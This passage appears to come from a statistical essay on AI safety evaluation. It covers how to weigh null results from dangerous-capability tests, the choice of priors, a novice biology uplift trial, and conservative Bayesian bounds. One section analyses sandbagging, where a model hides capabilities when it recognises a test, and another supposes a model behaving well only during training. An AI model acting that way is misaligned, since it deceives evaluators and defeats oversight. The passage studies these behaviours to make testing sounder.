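A Bayesian can directly assess whether the capability is absent, but her prior has to give absence a probability above zero. A smooth prior over the harm rate, such as the uniform prior, gives zero probability to a rate of exactly zero, and no number of clean trials can raise that probability. She might instead give 50 percent to "the capability is absent", in which case the harm rate is zero, and 50 percent to "the capability is present". She must then specify how often a model with the capability would show it.

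This choice can greatly affect what she concludes from the 520 prompts that produced no harmful output. If she thinks that a model with the capability is equally likely to have any harm rate from 0 to 100 percent, her probability that the capability is absent rises from 50 to 99.8 percent. If she instead thinks that each order of magnitude from one in a million to 100 percent is equally likely, it rises only to 66 percent, because many of the harm rates she considers are so low that 520 prompts would probably produce no harmful output.

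Testers can replace this guess with a measurement. They run the same campaign on a positive control, which is a model known to have the capability, and count how often they find it. Let *q* be this detection rate and π the prior probability that the capability is present. If a campaign never reports a capability that isn't there, then after *n* independent campaigns that find nothing:

$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-q)^n}{\pi(1-q)^n + (1-\pi)}$$

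The table gives the results for two detection rates.

| Prior probability of the capability | After one null campaign, *q* = 90% | After two, *q* = 90% | After one, *q* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 9% | 1% | 41% |
| 90% | 47% | 8% | 86% |

With a detection rate of 90 percent, one campaign that finds nothing divides the odds that the model has the capability by ten. Someone who was 90 percent sure that the capability was there would still be about 47 percent sure, which is not reassuring. A frequentist whose null hypothesis is that the model has the capability gets a p-value of 10 percent from one such campaign and 1 percent from two, so she needs two to meet the usual 5 percent threshold. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls, but that almost none report the detection rate, which is needed to weigh a null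 result.

The detection rate is itself an estimate. If the testers ran ten campaigns on the positive control and found the capability in nine, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on the true rate is 61 percent, and a cautious frequentist would need four null campaigns instead of two. A Bayesian might start with a uniform prior over the detection rate and update it on the same ten campaigns. If she also starts with a 50 percent probability that the capability is present, two null campaigns lower that probability to 3.7 percent, compared with 1 percent in the table.

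Ten campaigns on one control model also can't show whether each new campaign is an independent chance to find the capability. A detection rate of 90 percent could mean that each campaign has a 90 percent chance of success against any model with the capability, or that the method always works on nine in ten such models and never on the rest. In the second case, a prior probability of 50 percent that the capability is present falls to 9 percent after one failed campaign, and further failures with the same method don't lower it. A tester can guard against this by using several control models built in different ways and by varying the method between campaigns.

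False alarms also weaken a null result. Judges may credit a model with success because its instructions sound convincing, even though they wouldn't work. If this happens in 85 percent of campaigns against models that lack the capability, a null result is unusual whether or not the model has the capability. With a detection rate of 90 percent, one null result then lowers a prior of 50 percent only to 40 percent. In Kaur's illustration, five null results at these rates provide less evidence of absence than one null result from a campaign with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. A high rate of successful attacks is therefore a poor measure of a campaign's quality.

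Many capabilities come in degrees, and the detection rate then affects how far testers underestimate them. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, place dangers on a single scale and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. If the model's true level is $y_t$ and the tests have sensitivity *r*(*u*) at level *u*, the probability that the estimate is no higher than *y* is:

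$$F(y) = \exp\left(-\int_{y}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

If the sensitivity is 2 at every level, the estimate is half a level too low on average and more than one level too low about 14 percent of the time. It is never too high, because the formula assumes that tests above the model's true level always fail. Bova and colleagues warn that the underestimate will grow if developers build more capable models without improving the tests for more severe dangers.

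### When a model underperforms on purpose

A model might recognize that it is being tested and hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. Kaur points out that the detection rate measured on a positive control would then overstate the rate for the model under test. If the true rate is 30 percent, a test campaign that finds nothing lowers the probability that the capability is present from 50 percent to only 41 percent. A Bayesian who uses the measured rate of 90 percent will report 9 percent and be far too confident that the capability is absent.

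The frequentist calculation fails for the same reason, since power is also a detection rate. A tester who plans two independent campaigns and assumes each has a 90 percent chance of detecting the capability expects to miss it 1 percent of the time. If the true rate is 30 percent, she will miss it 49 percent of the time, and she would need nine independent campaigns to bring the chance of a miss below 5 percent.

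Even nine null campaigns may not be enough, because a model that hides its ability in one campaign may well hide it in all of them. Suppose a model with the capability has a two-thirds chance of always hiding it under test, and that campaigns otherwise find it 90 percent of the time. A single campaign then has a detection rate of 30 percent, as before. But two null campaigns lower a prior of 50 percent only to 40 percent, and a thousand more would leave it there. Nine independent null campaigns with the same detection rate would lower it to 4 percent. Kaur derives the general point from information theory. If everything the testers see depends on a single strategy that the model adopts under test, then no combination of tests can provide more information than that strategy contains.

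A Bayesian can include a probability that the model sandbags, but she can't learn how often capable models sandbag from test campaigns that find nothing. A frequentist can't get a guarantee that holds for every possible model, because a model that hides a capability perfectly produces the same results as a model without it. She has to assume a limit on how much hiding is possible. Both need evidence from outside the campaigns, such as a reason to think the model couldn't recognize the test.

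UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asks for evidence of this kind in its template for an inability argument, the argument that a system is safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. The developer presents test results and explains why the tests were sufficient, which might include evidence that the testers followed best practice for preventing both sandbagging and under-elicitation, where testers fail to bring out the model's full capabilities. The institute considers the argument good for systems with low enough capabilities, but thinks that confidence in it should fall as test results approach the danger threshold. This makes sense because the tests would have to miss a lot of capability for a model that scores far below the threshold to be dangerous, while a small shortfall in elicitation could matter for a model just under it.

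### Opposite conclusions from the same data

Bayesian and frequentist analyses can reach opposite conclusions about a yes-or-no question even when they use the same data and likelihood. *Could Fisher, Jeffreys and Neyman Have Agreed on Testing?* (Berger, 2003) gives an example with ten measurements whose spread is known. The null hypothesis is that the true average is exactly zero. The observed average is 2.3 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of 0.021, so the result is significant by the usual standard. But a Bayesian who starts at even odds and uses a conventional prior for the size of any effect ends with a probability of 0.28 that the null hypothesis is true. At 2.9 standard errors, the p-value is 0.0037 and the probability of the null hypothesis is still 0.11.

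The p-value is calculated from the null hypothesis alone, while the posterior also depends on how probable the result is under the alternative. An average 2.3 standard errors from zero is improbable if there is no effect, but not especially probable if the effect could be anywhere in a wide range. Berger uses a simulation to show how misleading it can be to read p-values as error probabilities. If half of all null hypotheses tested are true, then among those with a p-value near 0.05, at least 22 percent are true, and typically more than half.

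The disagreement grows with the sample size, an effect statisticians call Lindley's paradox. Suppose a tester checks a model for dangerous knowledge with questions that have two possible answers. A model without the knowledge guesses, and has exactly a 50 percent chance of getting each question right. A Bayesian starts with even odds that the model has the knowledge, and assumes that if it does, its accuracy is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100 percent. The table compares three results with nearly the same p-value.

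| Questions | Correct answers | Share correct | One-sided p-value | Probability that the model is guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 223 | 55.8% | 1.2% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 5,115 | 51.2% | 1.1% | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 501,150 | 50.1% | 1.1% | 97% |

A frequentist who tests at the 5 percent level rejects the hypothesis that the model is guessing in every row, and concludes that it has the knowledge. In the last row, the Bayesian is nearly certain that it doesn't. A guessing model would rarely score 50.1 percent on a million questions, but under her prior a model with the knowledge is even less likely to get that score, because almost all such models would score much higher.

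Her conclusion depends on that prior. If she had instead expected a model with the knowledge to score between 50 and 52 percent, then 5,115 correct answers out of 10,000 would have left only an 11 percent probability that the model was guessing, which reverses her conclusion. Neither prior is obviously wrong.

Few regulators would care whether a model's accuracy is 50 or 51 percent, however. Berger notes that the two schools disagree mainly when the null hypothesis is precise, such as "exactly no effect", and that they often get similar numbers for a one-sided question. After 5,115 correct answers out of 10,000, for example, both schools will say that the accuracy is almost certainly below 60 percent. Asking about a threshold, as Bukkapatnam and Karuturi do, therefore avoids much of the paradox, but the tester no longer learns whether the capability is completely absent.

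### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports frequentist and Bayesian results that seem to support different conclusions. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were chemically and biologically unconnected stand-ins, so nobody made a dangerous virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

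The researchers had registered completion of the three core tasks in advance as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI access (5.2 percent) completed them, compared with five of the other 76 (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, and the p-value is 0.759.

The null hypothesis was that AI access doesn't help, so the burden of proof was on the claim that it does, and the trial didn't meet it. The researchers had planned for 90 percent power, assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish, but far fewer did. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. By Neyman's standard, its failure to find a difference does very little to confirm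 that AI access doesn't help.

The confidence interval does support a limited negative claim. Since 3 lies above the interval, we can reject the opposite null hypothesis, that AI access at least triples the completion rate, with an error rate of about 2.5 percent. This is some evidence of safety for a regulator who worries only about a tripling. It doesn't help a regulator who worries about a doubling, because 2 lies inside the interval, so we can't reject the hypothesis that AI access at least doubles the rate.

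After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that access helps at all. The credible interval is for one hypothetical new task, whereas the confidence interval is for completing all three core tasks, so their identical upper limits are a coincidence.

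For the core tasks, the Bayesian estimate is a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, while the observed ratio is 0.79. The difference comes mostly from the extra data. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. The Bayesian model assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so this success raises its estimate for the others. A frequentist could fit a similar model and would probably get a similar estimate. The Bayesian analysis also does not give a separate probability to "no effect at all", so this is not a case of Lindley's paradox.

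A reader who accepts the statistical model can infer from the Bayesian result that AI access probably helped somewhat, but probably didn't more than double success on a typical task. This result deserves somewhat less weight because the researchers chose the model after the trial, although the alternatives they tried gave broadly similar pooled estimates. The frequentist result is compatible with the Bayesian one, but supports only the conclusion that the trial didn't show that AI access helps people complete the core tasks.

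The trial also had no positive control. A third group with help from an experienced biologist would have shown whether eight weeks was long enough for good help to raise completion rates. If that group had also mostly failed, the low completion rates would have been weak evidence about whether AI helps. The participants may also have got less help from the models than the models could give. They had only four hours of training in using them, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model.

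A different endpoint can give a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology tasks. Access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent (odds ratio 4.16, 95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Answering questions and writing code are much closer to what a language model does than growing cells is, so the larger effect doesn't contradict the laboratory trial. But a negative finding on either endpoint can't support a general claim that AI gives novices no dangerous help.

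The trial also cannot support such a claim about current models. Its participants started in June 2025 with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not suitably estimate the worst case, or what people could do with additional tools built around the models.

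## Where a prior about a model can come from

An evaluator who starts at even odds that a model is dangerous has usually assumed that number. A regulator who has to rely on the posterior needs a better reason to accept the prior. The evaluator could instead base it on the record of earlier models, expert judgment, a convention for expressing ignorance, or a theory about what training produces.

### The record of earlier models

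Earlier models can provide the kind of prior that Neyman accepted, one that records how often a known process has produced each result. Suppose a developer has released 12 models, and years of use have shown that none was dangerous. To turn this record into a probability for the thirteenth model, an evaluator has to treat the models as exchangeable. This means that her probability for any pattern of safe and dangerous models depends only on how many there are of each, whatever their order. De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an endless series this way reasons as if each model were independently dangerous with the same unknown probability, and as if she had a prior over that probability. If that prior is uniform, then after *k* safe models and no dangerous ones:

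$$P(\text{next model is dangerous}) = \frac{1}{k+2}$$

For the thirteenth model this is 1 in 14, or about 7 percent, and 520 clean trials would lower it to about 1 in 1,400. The evaluator could start from 1 percent only if the model had 98 safe predecessors. A record that long would probably include models too weak to be dangerous.

The order of the earlier models matters when each is more capable than the last. Suppose five successive models complete 1, 2, 5, 11 and 24 percent of a set of hard laboratory-planning tasks. An evaluator who treats the models as exchangeable would expect the sixth to complete about 9 percent, the average of the five, whereas one who notices that the rate roughly doubles each time would expect about 50 percent. An evaluator can account for this trend by fitting a curve of completion rate against capability and treating only the deviations from it as exchangeable,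 but the curve must be extrapolated for a model more capable than all its predecessors.

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a comparison group the reference-class problem. Each of the 12 models was once the most capable its developer had built, so the developer could count 12 cases in which its most capable model yet was safe. But if danger begins at some level of capability, safe models below that level give little indication of how close the next model is to it. Repeated runs of a single training process avoid the problem, but the developer can afford them only for small models and has to assume that large models vary between runs in the same way.

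Researchers who try to shorten ordinary benchmarks face a similar difficulty. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of their methods, notes that using earlier models' answers works only if the old patterns carry over to the new model. After a large gain in performance, these methods may have less advantage over picking questions at random. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicted the scores of 27 newly released models from older models' scores and a few known scores for each new model. The median error fell from 9.2 with one known score to 2.6 with ten, partly because known scores count as having no error. Still, the paper concludes that a small test of the new model helps more than adding more older models.

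Frequentists can also use the record without having to trust it. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, fit a Bayesian model to earlier models' answers and use its predictions to decide which questions to ask a new one. Each answer then contributes this quantity to the estimate of the new model's accuracy:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat p_j + \frac{1}{N}\,\frac{z_I - \hat p_I}{q(I)}$$

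Here *N* is the number of questions in the benchmark, $\hat p_j$ is the predicted chance of a correct answer to question *j*, *I* is the question drawn, $q(I)$ is the probability of drawing it, and $z_I$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the predicted accuracy. The second term corrects it, and on average equals the error in the prediction, however bad the prediction is. Good predictions reduce the number of questions needed by up to a factor of five, while bad ones widen the interval without biasing the estimate. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, similarly build confidence sequences from earlier models' results, and find that wrong predictions make the intervals narrow more slowly.

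This answers the regulator's objection, since she doesn't have to believe the prior. But the guarantee is approximate and needs many questions. Wu and colleagues calculate that one standard way of making it exact would give an interval of plus or minus 1.57 after 1,200 questions, even though accuracy can only lie between 0 and 1. They think sharper bounds may be possible. The approximation is least reliable for rare harms, where most samples contain no failures.

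### Learning the prior from related models and tasks

A hierarchical model estimates the prior from the data. Suppose a tester has results for ten related models. She assumes that their harm rates come from a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution whose *a* and *b* she doesn't know, and the spread of the observed rates tells her roughly what *a* and *b* are. Her estimate for a model with *k* harmful outputs in *n* trials is then:

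$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n} = \frac{n}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{k}{n} + \frac{a+b}{a+b+n}\cdot\frac{a}{a+b}$$

This is a weighted average of the model's own rate and the group's. If the ten models are much alike, *a* + *b* is large and the group's rate gets more weight. Statisticians call this partial pooling, because it lies between merging all the results and analysing each model alone. Using single estimates of *a* and *b* is Robbins's empirical Bayes method. A full Bayesian analysis instead gives *a* and *b* a prior, which matters less as the number of models grows.

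*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a fully Bayesian framework of this kind, developed at the UK's AI Security Institute. It pools results over tasks, subject areas and models. In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47 percent of 1,257 coding questions and 84 percent of 6,768 reasoning questions. A simple average over all the answers is about 78 percent, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical estimate of overall performance is about 66 percent, midway between the scores for the two areas, and its interval includes both scores.

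Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the two areas' scores would have given the same midpoint, but they don't think it would give a reliable margin of error. But two areas provide little evidence of how much areas differ in general, so the width of the hierarchical interval depends heavily on the prior for that difference. The method is more useful when there are many groups with few results in each. Luettgau and colleagues say it remains stable with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, which matters when a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

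NIST uses a closely related method, the generalized linear mixed model, which treats question difficulties as draws from a distribution. A frequentist can accept this because the questions represent a larger pool of similar ones. NIST applied the method to 22 AI models on three benchmarks and reported frequentist confidence intervals, which were narrower than those from simple averages. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, states that the method needs more assumptions about the benchmark but offers some ways to check them.

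Mixed models can also be fully Bayesian, like the one that *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted to 29,923 results from 54 models on nine benchmarks. Both schools therefore pool related results, but they differ over whether the quantities at the top of the hierarchy, such as *a* and *b*, have their own priors.

A prior learned from earlier results also inherits their errors, and many published scores come from a single run. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading one run can be by comparing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano on 80 prompts. In a single run, the judge preferred GPT-4o mini's answer on 41. After 50 responses per prompt, they estimated that the judge would prefer GPT-4o mini more than 75 percent of the time on 23 prompts (the most probable number), and GPT-4.1 nano about as reliably on roughly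 20 others. The near-even overall result had made the two models look interchangeable, though each was better on a different set of prompts.

Kher and colleagues' method is Bayesian but not hierarchical, since each prompt has its own independent beta prior. Unlike simple averages, it also shows where to sample next. By choosing the prompt expected to reduce the uncertainty most, they needed less than half as many responses for this comparison. On 100 harmful prompts, most of which GPT-4o mini reliably refused, the approach saved almost no responses at their chosen threshold. But repeated sampling showed, with 90 percent probability, that the model refused at least one of those prompts less than 2 percent of the time, and one such prompt is enough for an attacker.

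### What a borrowed prior gains and costs

Suppose a developer's earlier models had harm rates averaging 1 percent, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point, which a Beta(1, 99) prior fits. If a new model then produces no harmful output in 50 trials, the posterior is Beta(1, 149), with a mean of 0.67 percent and a 95 percent upper credible bound of 2.0 percent. The 95 percent upper confidence bound from the same trials is 5.8 percent. A frequentist would need 149 trials without harmful output to lower it to 2.0 percent, 99 more than the Bayesian analysis needed with this prior.

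Suppose the new model produces 3 harmful outputs in 50 trials. Its observed rate is 6 percent, but the posterior mean is only 2.7 percent, because partial pooling gives a weight of one third to the new model's own results and two thirds to the earlier models. The 95 percent credible bound is 5.1 percent, below the observed rate, while the confidence bound is 14.8 percent.

If the new model comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, 2.7 percent is the better estimate. Among many models from that distribution, those with 3 harmful outputs in 50 would have an average harm rate of 2.7 percent, and most of them would have produced more harmful outputs in the test than their true rates predict. But regulators worry most about a model that differs from the earlier ones, perhaps because the developer trained it in a new way, and for such a model the prior pulls the estimate down towards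 the harm rates of models it doesn't resemble.

The evaluator can check whether the new model belongs to the group her prior is based on by calculating how surprising the result is under that prior. Beta(1, 99) gives a 3.6 percent probability of three or more harmful outputs in 50 trials, which is low enough to make her doubt that the model belongs. A clean result would not raise this doubt. A model with a harm rate of 3 percent produces 50 clean trials 22 percent of the time, and the evaluator would then report an upper bound of 2.0 percent, below the true rate.

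She can partly protect herself by building the doubt into the prior. Suppose she assigns a 10 percent probability to the new model belonging to a worse group, whose harm rates follow a Beta(1, 19) distribution with a mean of 5 percent. After 50 clean trials, her estimate is 0.70 percent, almost the same as before. After 3 harmful outputs in 50 trials, it is 3.7 percent instead of 2.7 percent. But she now has to defend both the 10 percent and the 5 percent, and she can't get either number from the record of earlier models.

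### Expert judgement

When the record is too short to supply a prior, an evaluator can ask experts for one. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) traces the formal methods back to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which first tried to standardize them in 1975 and found that its experts disagreed widely. Cooke later developed a method that also tests the experts. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the unknown quantities and for calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.

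The analyst can check an expert's percentiles against the true answers. The true answer should fall outside an expert's 90 percent range on about one question in ten. If it falls outside on three of ten questions, the p-value for the hypothesis that the expert is accurate is 0.07, and if it falls outside on five, the p-value is 0.002. The analyst weights each expert by this p-value multiplied by a score for how narrow the expert's ranges are, and gives very inaccurate experts no weight. In the 33 studies that *Expert Elicitation* reviews, fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate.

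AI risk researchers have mostly adopted a different procedure, the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). As *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes it, experts first give estimates individually, then discuss their reasons and estimate again, and the organizers combine the second estimates without requiring agreement. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used the protocol to link test scores to harm. It showed cybersecurity experts the hardest hacking task that a hypothetical model could solve and asked how likely a criminal group would then be to develop and deploy malware successfully.

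The process is laborious. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) needed 50 sets of estimates from each expert for a single ransomware scenario. The nine experts were a convenience sample, chosen because the researchers could easily reach them.

Experts' forecasts about AI and biology have been wrong in both directions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the group with AI access would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2 percent did. With so few participants, the true rate could be as high as about 13 percent, still less than half the forecast. Virologists had the highest median forecast, at 40 percent. Superforecasters, people with a record of good predictions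 in other fields, were the most accurate, with a median of 16 percent. The differences between these groups are statistically noisy.

Experts made the opposite mistake about test scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that most of its experts and forecasters expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. An evaluator therefore can't correct for expert bias by shifting every estimate in the same direction.

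Experts also disagree by more than testing can easily resolve. Parry and colleagues asked for the probability that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. A quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005 percent and a quarter were at or above 1 percent, a 200-fold difference. For comparison, the 520 clean trials in the running example change the odds by a factor of about 110. The answers moved closer together after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's predictions.

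A regulator has some reason to accept an expert's prior if the expert has predicted well on similar questions. Testing bodies could build such records by asking experts to predict each new model's results before the tests begin. Experts may be unable to build a good record on harms that depend on what attackers choose to do. Colson and Cooke warn that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on human behavior.

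### Priors meant to express ignorance

An evaluator who distrusts both records and experts may choose a prior that is supposed to assume nothing. The usual choice is the uniform prior, but a prior that is flat in *p* isn't flat in the logarithm of *p*. If *p* is uniform between 0 and 1, the density of $u = \log_{10} p$ is:

$$f(u) = 10^{u} \ln 10, \qquad u \le 0$$

This density rises steeply towards $u = 0$, where the harm rate is 100 percent. The uniform prior gives 90 percent probability to harm rates above 10 percent, 9 percent to rates between 1 and 10 percent, and only 0.1 percent to rates below one in a thousand.

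Changing the unit of testing has the same effect. Suppose an evaluator thinks about sessions of 99 independent requests, and treats every probability of at least one harmful output in a session as equally likely. That probability is $s = 1-(1-p)^{99}$, and if *s* is uniform, then:

$$P(p \le x) = 1-(1-x)^{99}$$

This is the Beta(1, 99) distribution, the same prior that the developer needed a record of earlier models to justify. The evaluator reached it by claiming ignorance about sessions.

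Jeffreys's scale-independent rule avoids this problem, but the prior it gives depends on the test plan. For a fixed number of trials, the prior is Beta(½, ½). For a tester who stops at a set number of harmful outputs, it is proportional to $p^{-1}(1-p)^{-1/2}$, which puts far more weight near zero. A Bayesian who follows the rule must therefore change her prior when the stopping plan changes, even though Bayesian inference is not supposed to depend on that plan.

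Luettgau and colleagues argue that a uniform prior is often unreasonable, because evaluators know something about the difficulty of a test and about related models. They recommend mildly informative priors and checking whether data simulated from them look plausible. Whether a prior is mild depends on the quantity being estimated. One of their models puts a standard normal prior on the log-odds of the average success rate, which gives a 95 percent probability that the rate is between 12 and 88 percent. This suits a benchmark score, but as a prior for a harm rate it would give rates below 1 percent a probability of only about two in a million.

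A regulator can still have a good reason to accept a conventional prior. If she sets it in advance for every developer, nobody can adjust it to suit a particular model, and she can check how often the resulting bounds are wrong. The uniform prior does well on this check for harm rates because its upper bound nearly equals the confidence bound. She would then be accepting the prior for its error rate, which is a reason a frequentist would accept too.

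### Theories of what training produces

A theory of training could supply a prior for a model unlike any before it. For example, many developers reduce harmful behavior by scoring a model's outputs during training and penalizing the bad ones. If a behavior occurs with probability *p* per scored output, the chance that it never occurs in *N* outputs is $(1-p)^N$. With one million scored outputs, a behavior with a rate of one in a thousand would occur about 1,000 times, so training would have many opportunities to suppress it. A behavior with a rate of one in ten million would have a 90 percent chance of never occurring, so training probably would never penalize it directly.

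This argument supports a prior with little weight on common harms, but it doesn't determine how to spread the remaining weight over rare ones. That depends on how well penalizing one kind of harm in training reduces other kinds that never came up there. The argument also relies on the model behaving the same way in training and in use. Someone who thinks a capable model might recognize training and behave well only there will accept the arithmetic but reject the prior.

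The regulator can inspect the reasons behind a theoretical prior but can't easily check the number. The developer can test the theory by using it to predict how often small models will show a behavior, then training enough of them to find out. If the predictions succeed, the regulator has evidence for the theory, though she must still judge whether it applies to much larger models. A theory that identifies which changes in training affect the harm rate also helps with the reference-class problem, because it gives the evaluator grounds for choosing which earlier models to compare.

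### The developer's interest in a favorable prior

Whatever the source of the prior, a developer that wants to release a model benefits from a low prior probability of danger. Suppose the model's harm rate is either 1 percent or 0.1 percent, and the regulator requires a posterior probability of at most 0.1 percent for the higher rate. An evaluator who starts at even odds needs 764 clean trials to meet that standard, one who starts at 1 percent needs 256, and one who starts at 0.1 percent needs none. A developer can lower the prior without saying anything false, by choosing which earlier models to count or which experts to ask.

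One remedy is to let somebody else choose the prior. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes a related point about AI agents with built-in priors. It argues that if the designer chose an agent's prior, that prior is part of what needs evaluating, so it makes little sense to judge the agent's behavior by it. The paper uses the beliefs of the designer or a third party instead. For a decision about release, using the designer's beliefs raises the same difficulty, which leaves those of the third party.

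Outside assessors can also withhold the test from the developer. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data their developers cannot see. But outside assessors vary in how independent they are. An assessor whom the developer pays, and who hopes for more work, also has a reason to prefer a low prior.

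Publishing the prior before testing prevents a developer from adjusting it to the result. After seeing 3 harmful outputs in 50 trials, a developer could lower its credible bound from 5.1 to 0.74 percent by switching from Beta(1, 99) to Beta(1, 999). A published prior may still be too optimistic, but critics can respond before testing begins. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) argues that explicit priors are useful because they give assessors something definite to disagree about. Over several releases, outsiders can also score a developer's published priors against later results, as Cooke's method does with experts.

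Sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other priors to see whether the conclusion survives. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) did this in a study of how language models' choices change as their output becomes more random. It tried three alternatives to its main prior. The effect stayed clearly negative in both experiments with GPT-4o and inconclusive in both with Claude, so readers don't have to accept the main prior to accept those findings. A safety test may not be so fortunate, as the 95 percent credible bounds for the 50-trial example show:

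| Prior | Average harm rate before testing | Bound after 0 harmful in 50 | Bound after 3 harmful in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.1% | 0.29% | 0.74% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 2.0% | 5.1% |
| Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 4.2% | 10.9% |
| Uniform | 50% | 5.7% | 14.5% |

If the standard is a bound below 5 percent, the clean model passes under every prior except the uniform one, and with eight more clean trials it would pass under that one too. The model with 3 harmful outputs passes only under the most optimistic prior, so the case for releasing it depends on that prior. Somebody other than the developer has to choose the range of priors for this comparison to be useful, since a developer could leave out a prior under which its model fails. The developer and its critics might agree on one point of the curve, such as a minimum probability that the harm rate is below 0.1 percent, even though they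 may never agree on the whole curve.

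## Using only the part of a prior that can be defended

Conservative Bayesian inference needs only one point on the prior curve. The assessor states only the part of her prior that she has evidence for. She then calculates the lowest posterior probability that any prior consistent with that part would give to the claim she wants to make. Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood and three colleagues introduced the method in 2011 for safety-critical software such as nuclear reactor protection systems.

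### The worst prior that fits

Let *b* be the limit that the developer wants to claim for the harm rate *p*, say 0.1 percent. The assessor states one thing about her prior:

$$P(p \le \varepsilon) = \theta$$

Here ε is a goal stricter than *b*, and θ is her confidence, before testing, that the model meets it. Suppose ε is one in 100,000 and θ is 0.9. She doesn't say how the 90 percent is spread over rates below ε, or where the other 10 percent lies above it.

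To find the worst case, take the 90 percent first. Of all the rates up to ε, ε itself is the least likely to produce a clean run, so the test gives the goal the least support if the whole 90 percent sits there. Any part of the remaining 10 percent that lay between ε and *b* would count in favor of the claim, so in the worst case all of it lies above *b*. A rate just above *b* is the hardest of these to rule out, because it produces clean runs most often. The worst prior therefore has only two points, with probability θ at ε and 1 − θ just above *b*. After *n* clean trials, Bayes' theorem gives:

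$$P(p \le b \mid n \text{ clean}) \ge \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

For the 520 clean trials of the running example, the result is 93.8 percent. A prior that put the doubtful 10 percent at a harm rate of 1 percent would fit the assessor's statement equally well and would give 99.9 percent. She reports the lower figure because she can't defend either prior over the other. She doesn't have to believe the two-point prior that gives this figure. Salako and Muhammad explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) that the assessor's actual beliefs are the constraints, and that this worst prior is only a cautious reading of them.

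Solving for *n* gives the number of clean trials needed for a posterior probability of *c*:

$$n = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{c}{1-c}\cdot\dfrac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)}{\ln\left(\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{1-b}\right)}$$

### Fewer miles or more

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to self-driving cars, with each mile as one trial. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. In a widely cited study, the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, had used the classical frequentist method to calculate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to support a claim, with 95 percent confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than human drivers'.

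Zhao and colleagues set ε at a hundredth of the human rate. An assessor who is 90 percent confident that the cars meet this goal needs 69 million miles of driving, and one who is 10 percent confident needs 476 million. The conservative method can require less driving than the classical one because it uses information that the classical one leaves out. With θ at 0.9, the test only has to raise a probability from 90 to 95 percent.

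The same formula applies to a language model. The table uses an ε of one in 100,000 and a 95 percent standard.

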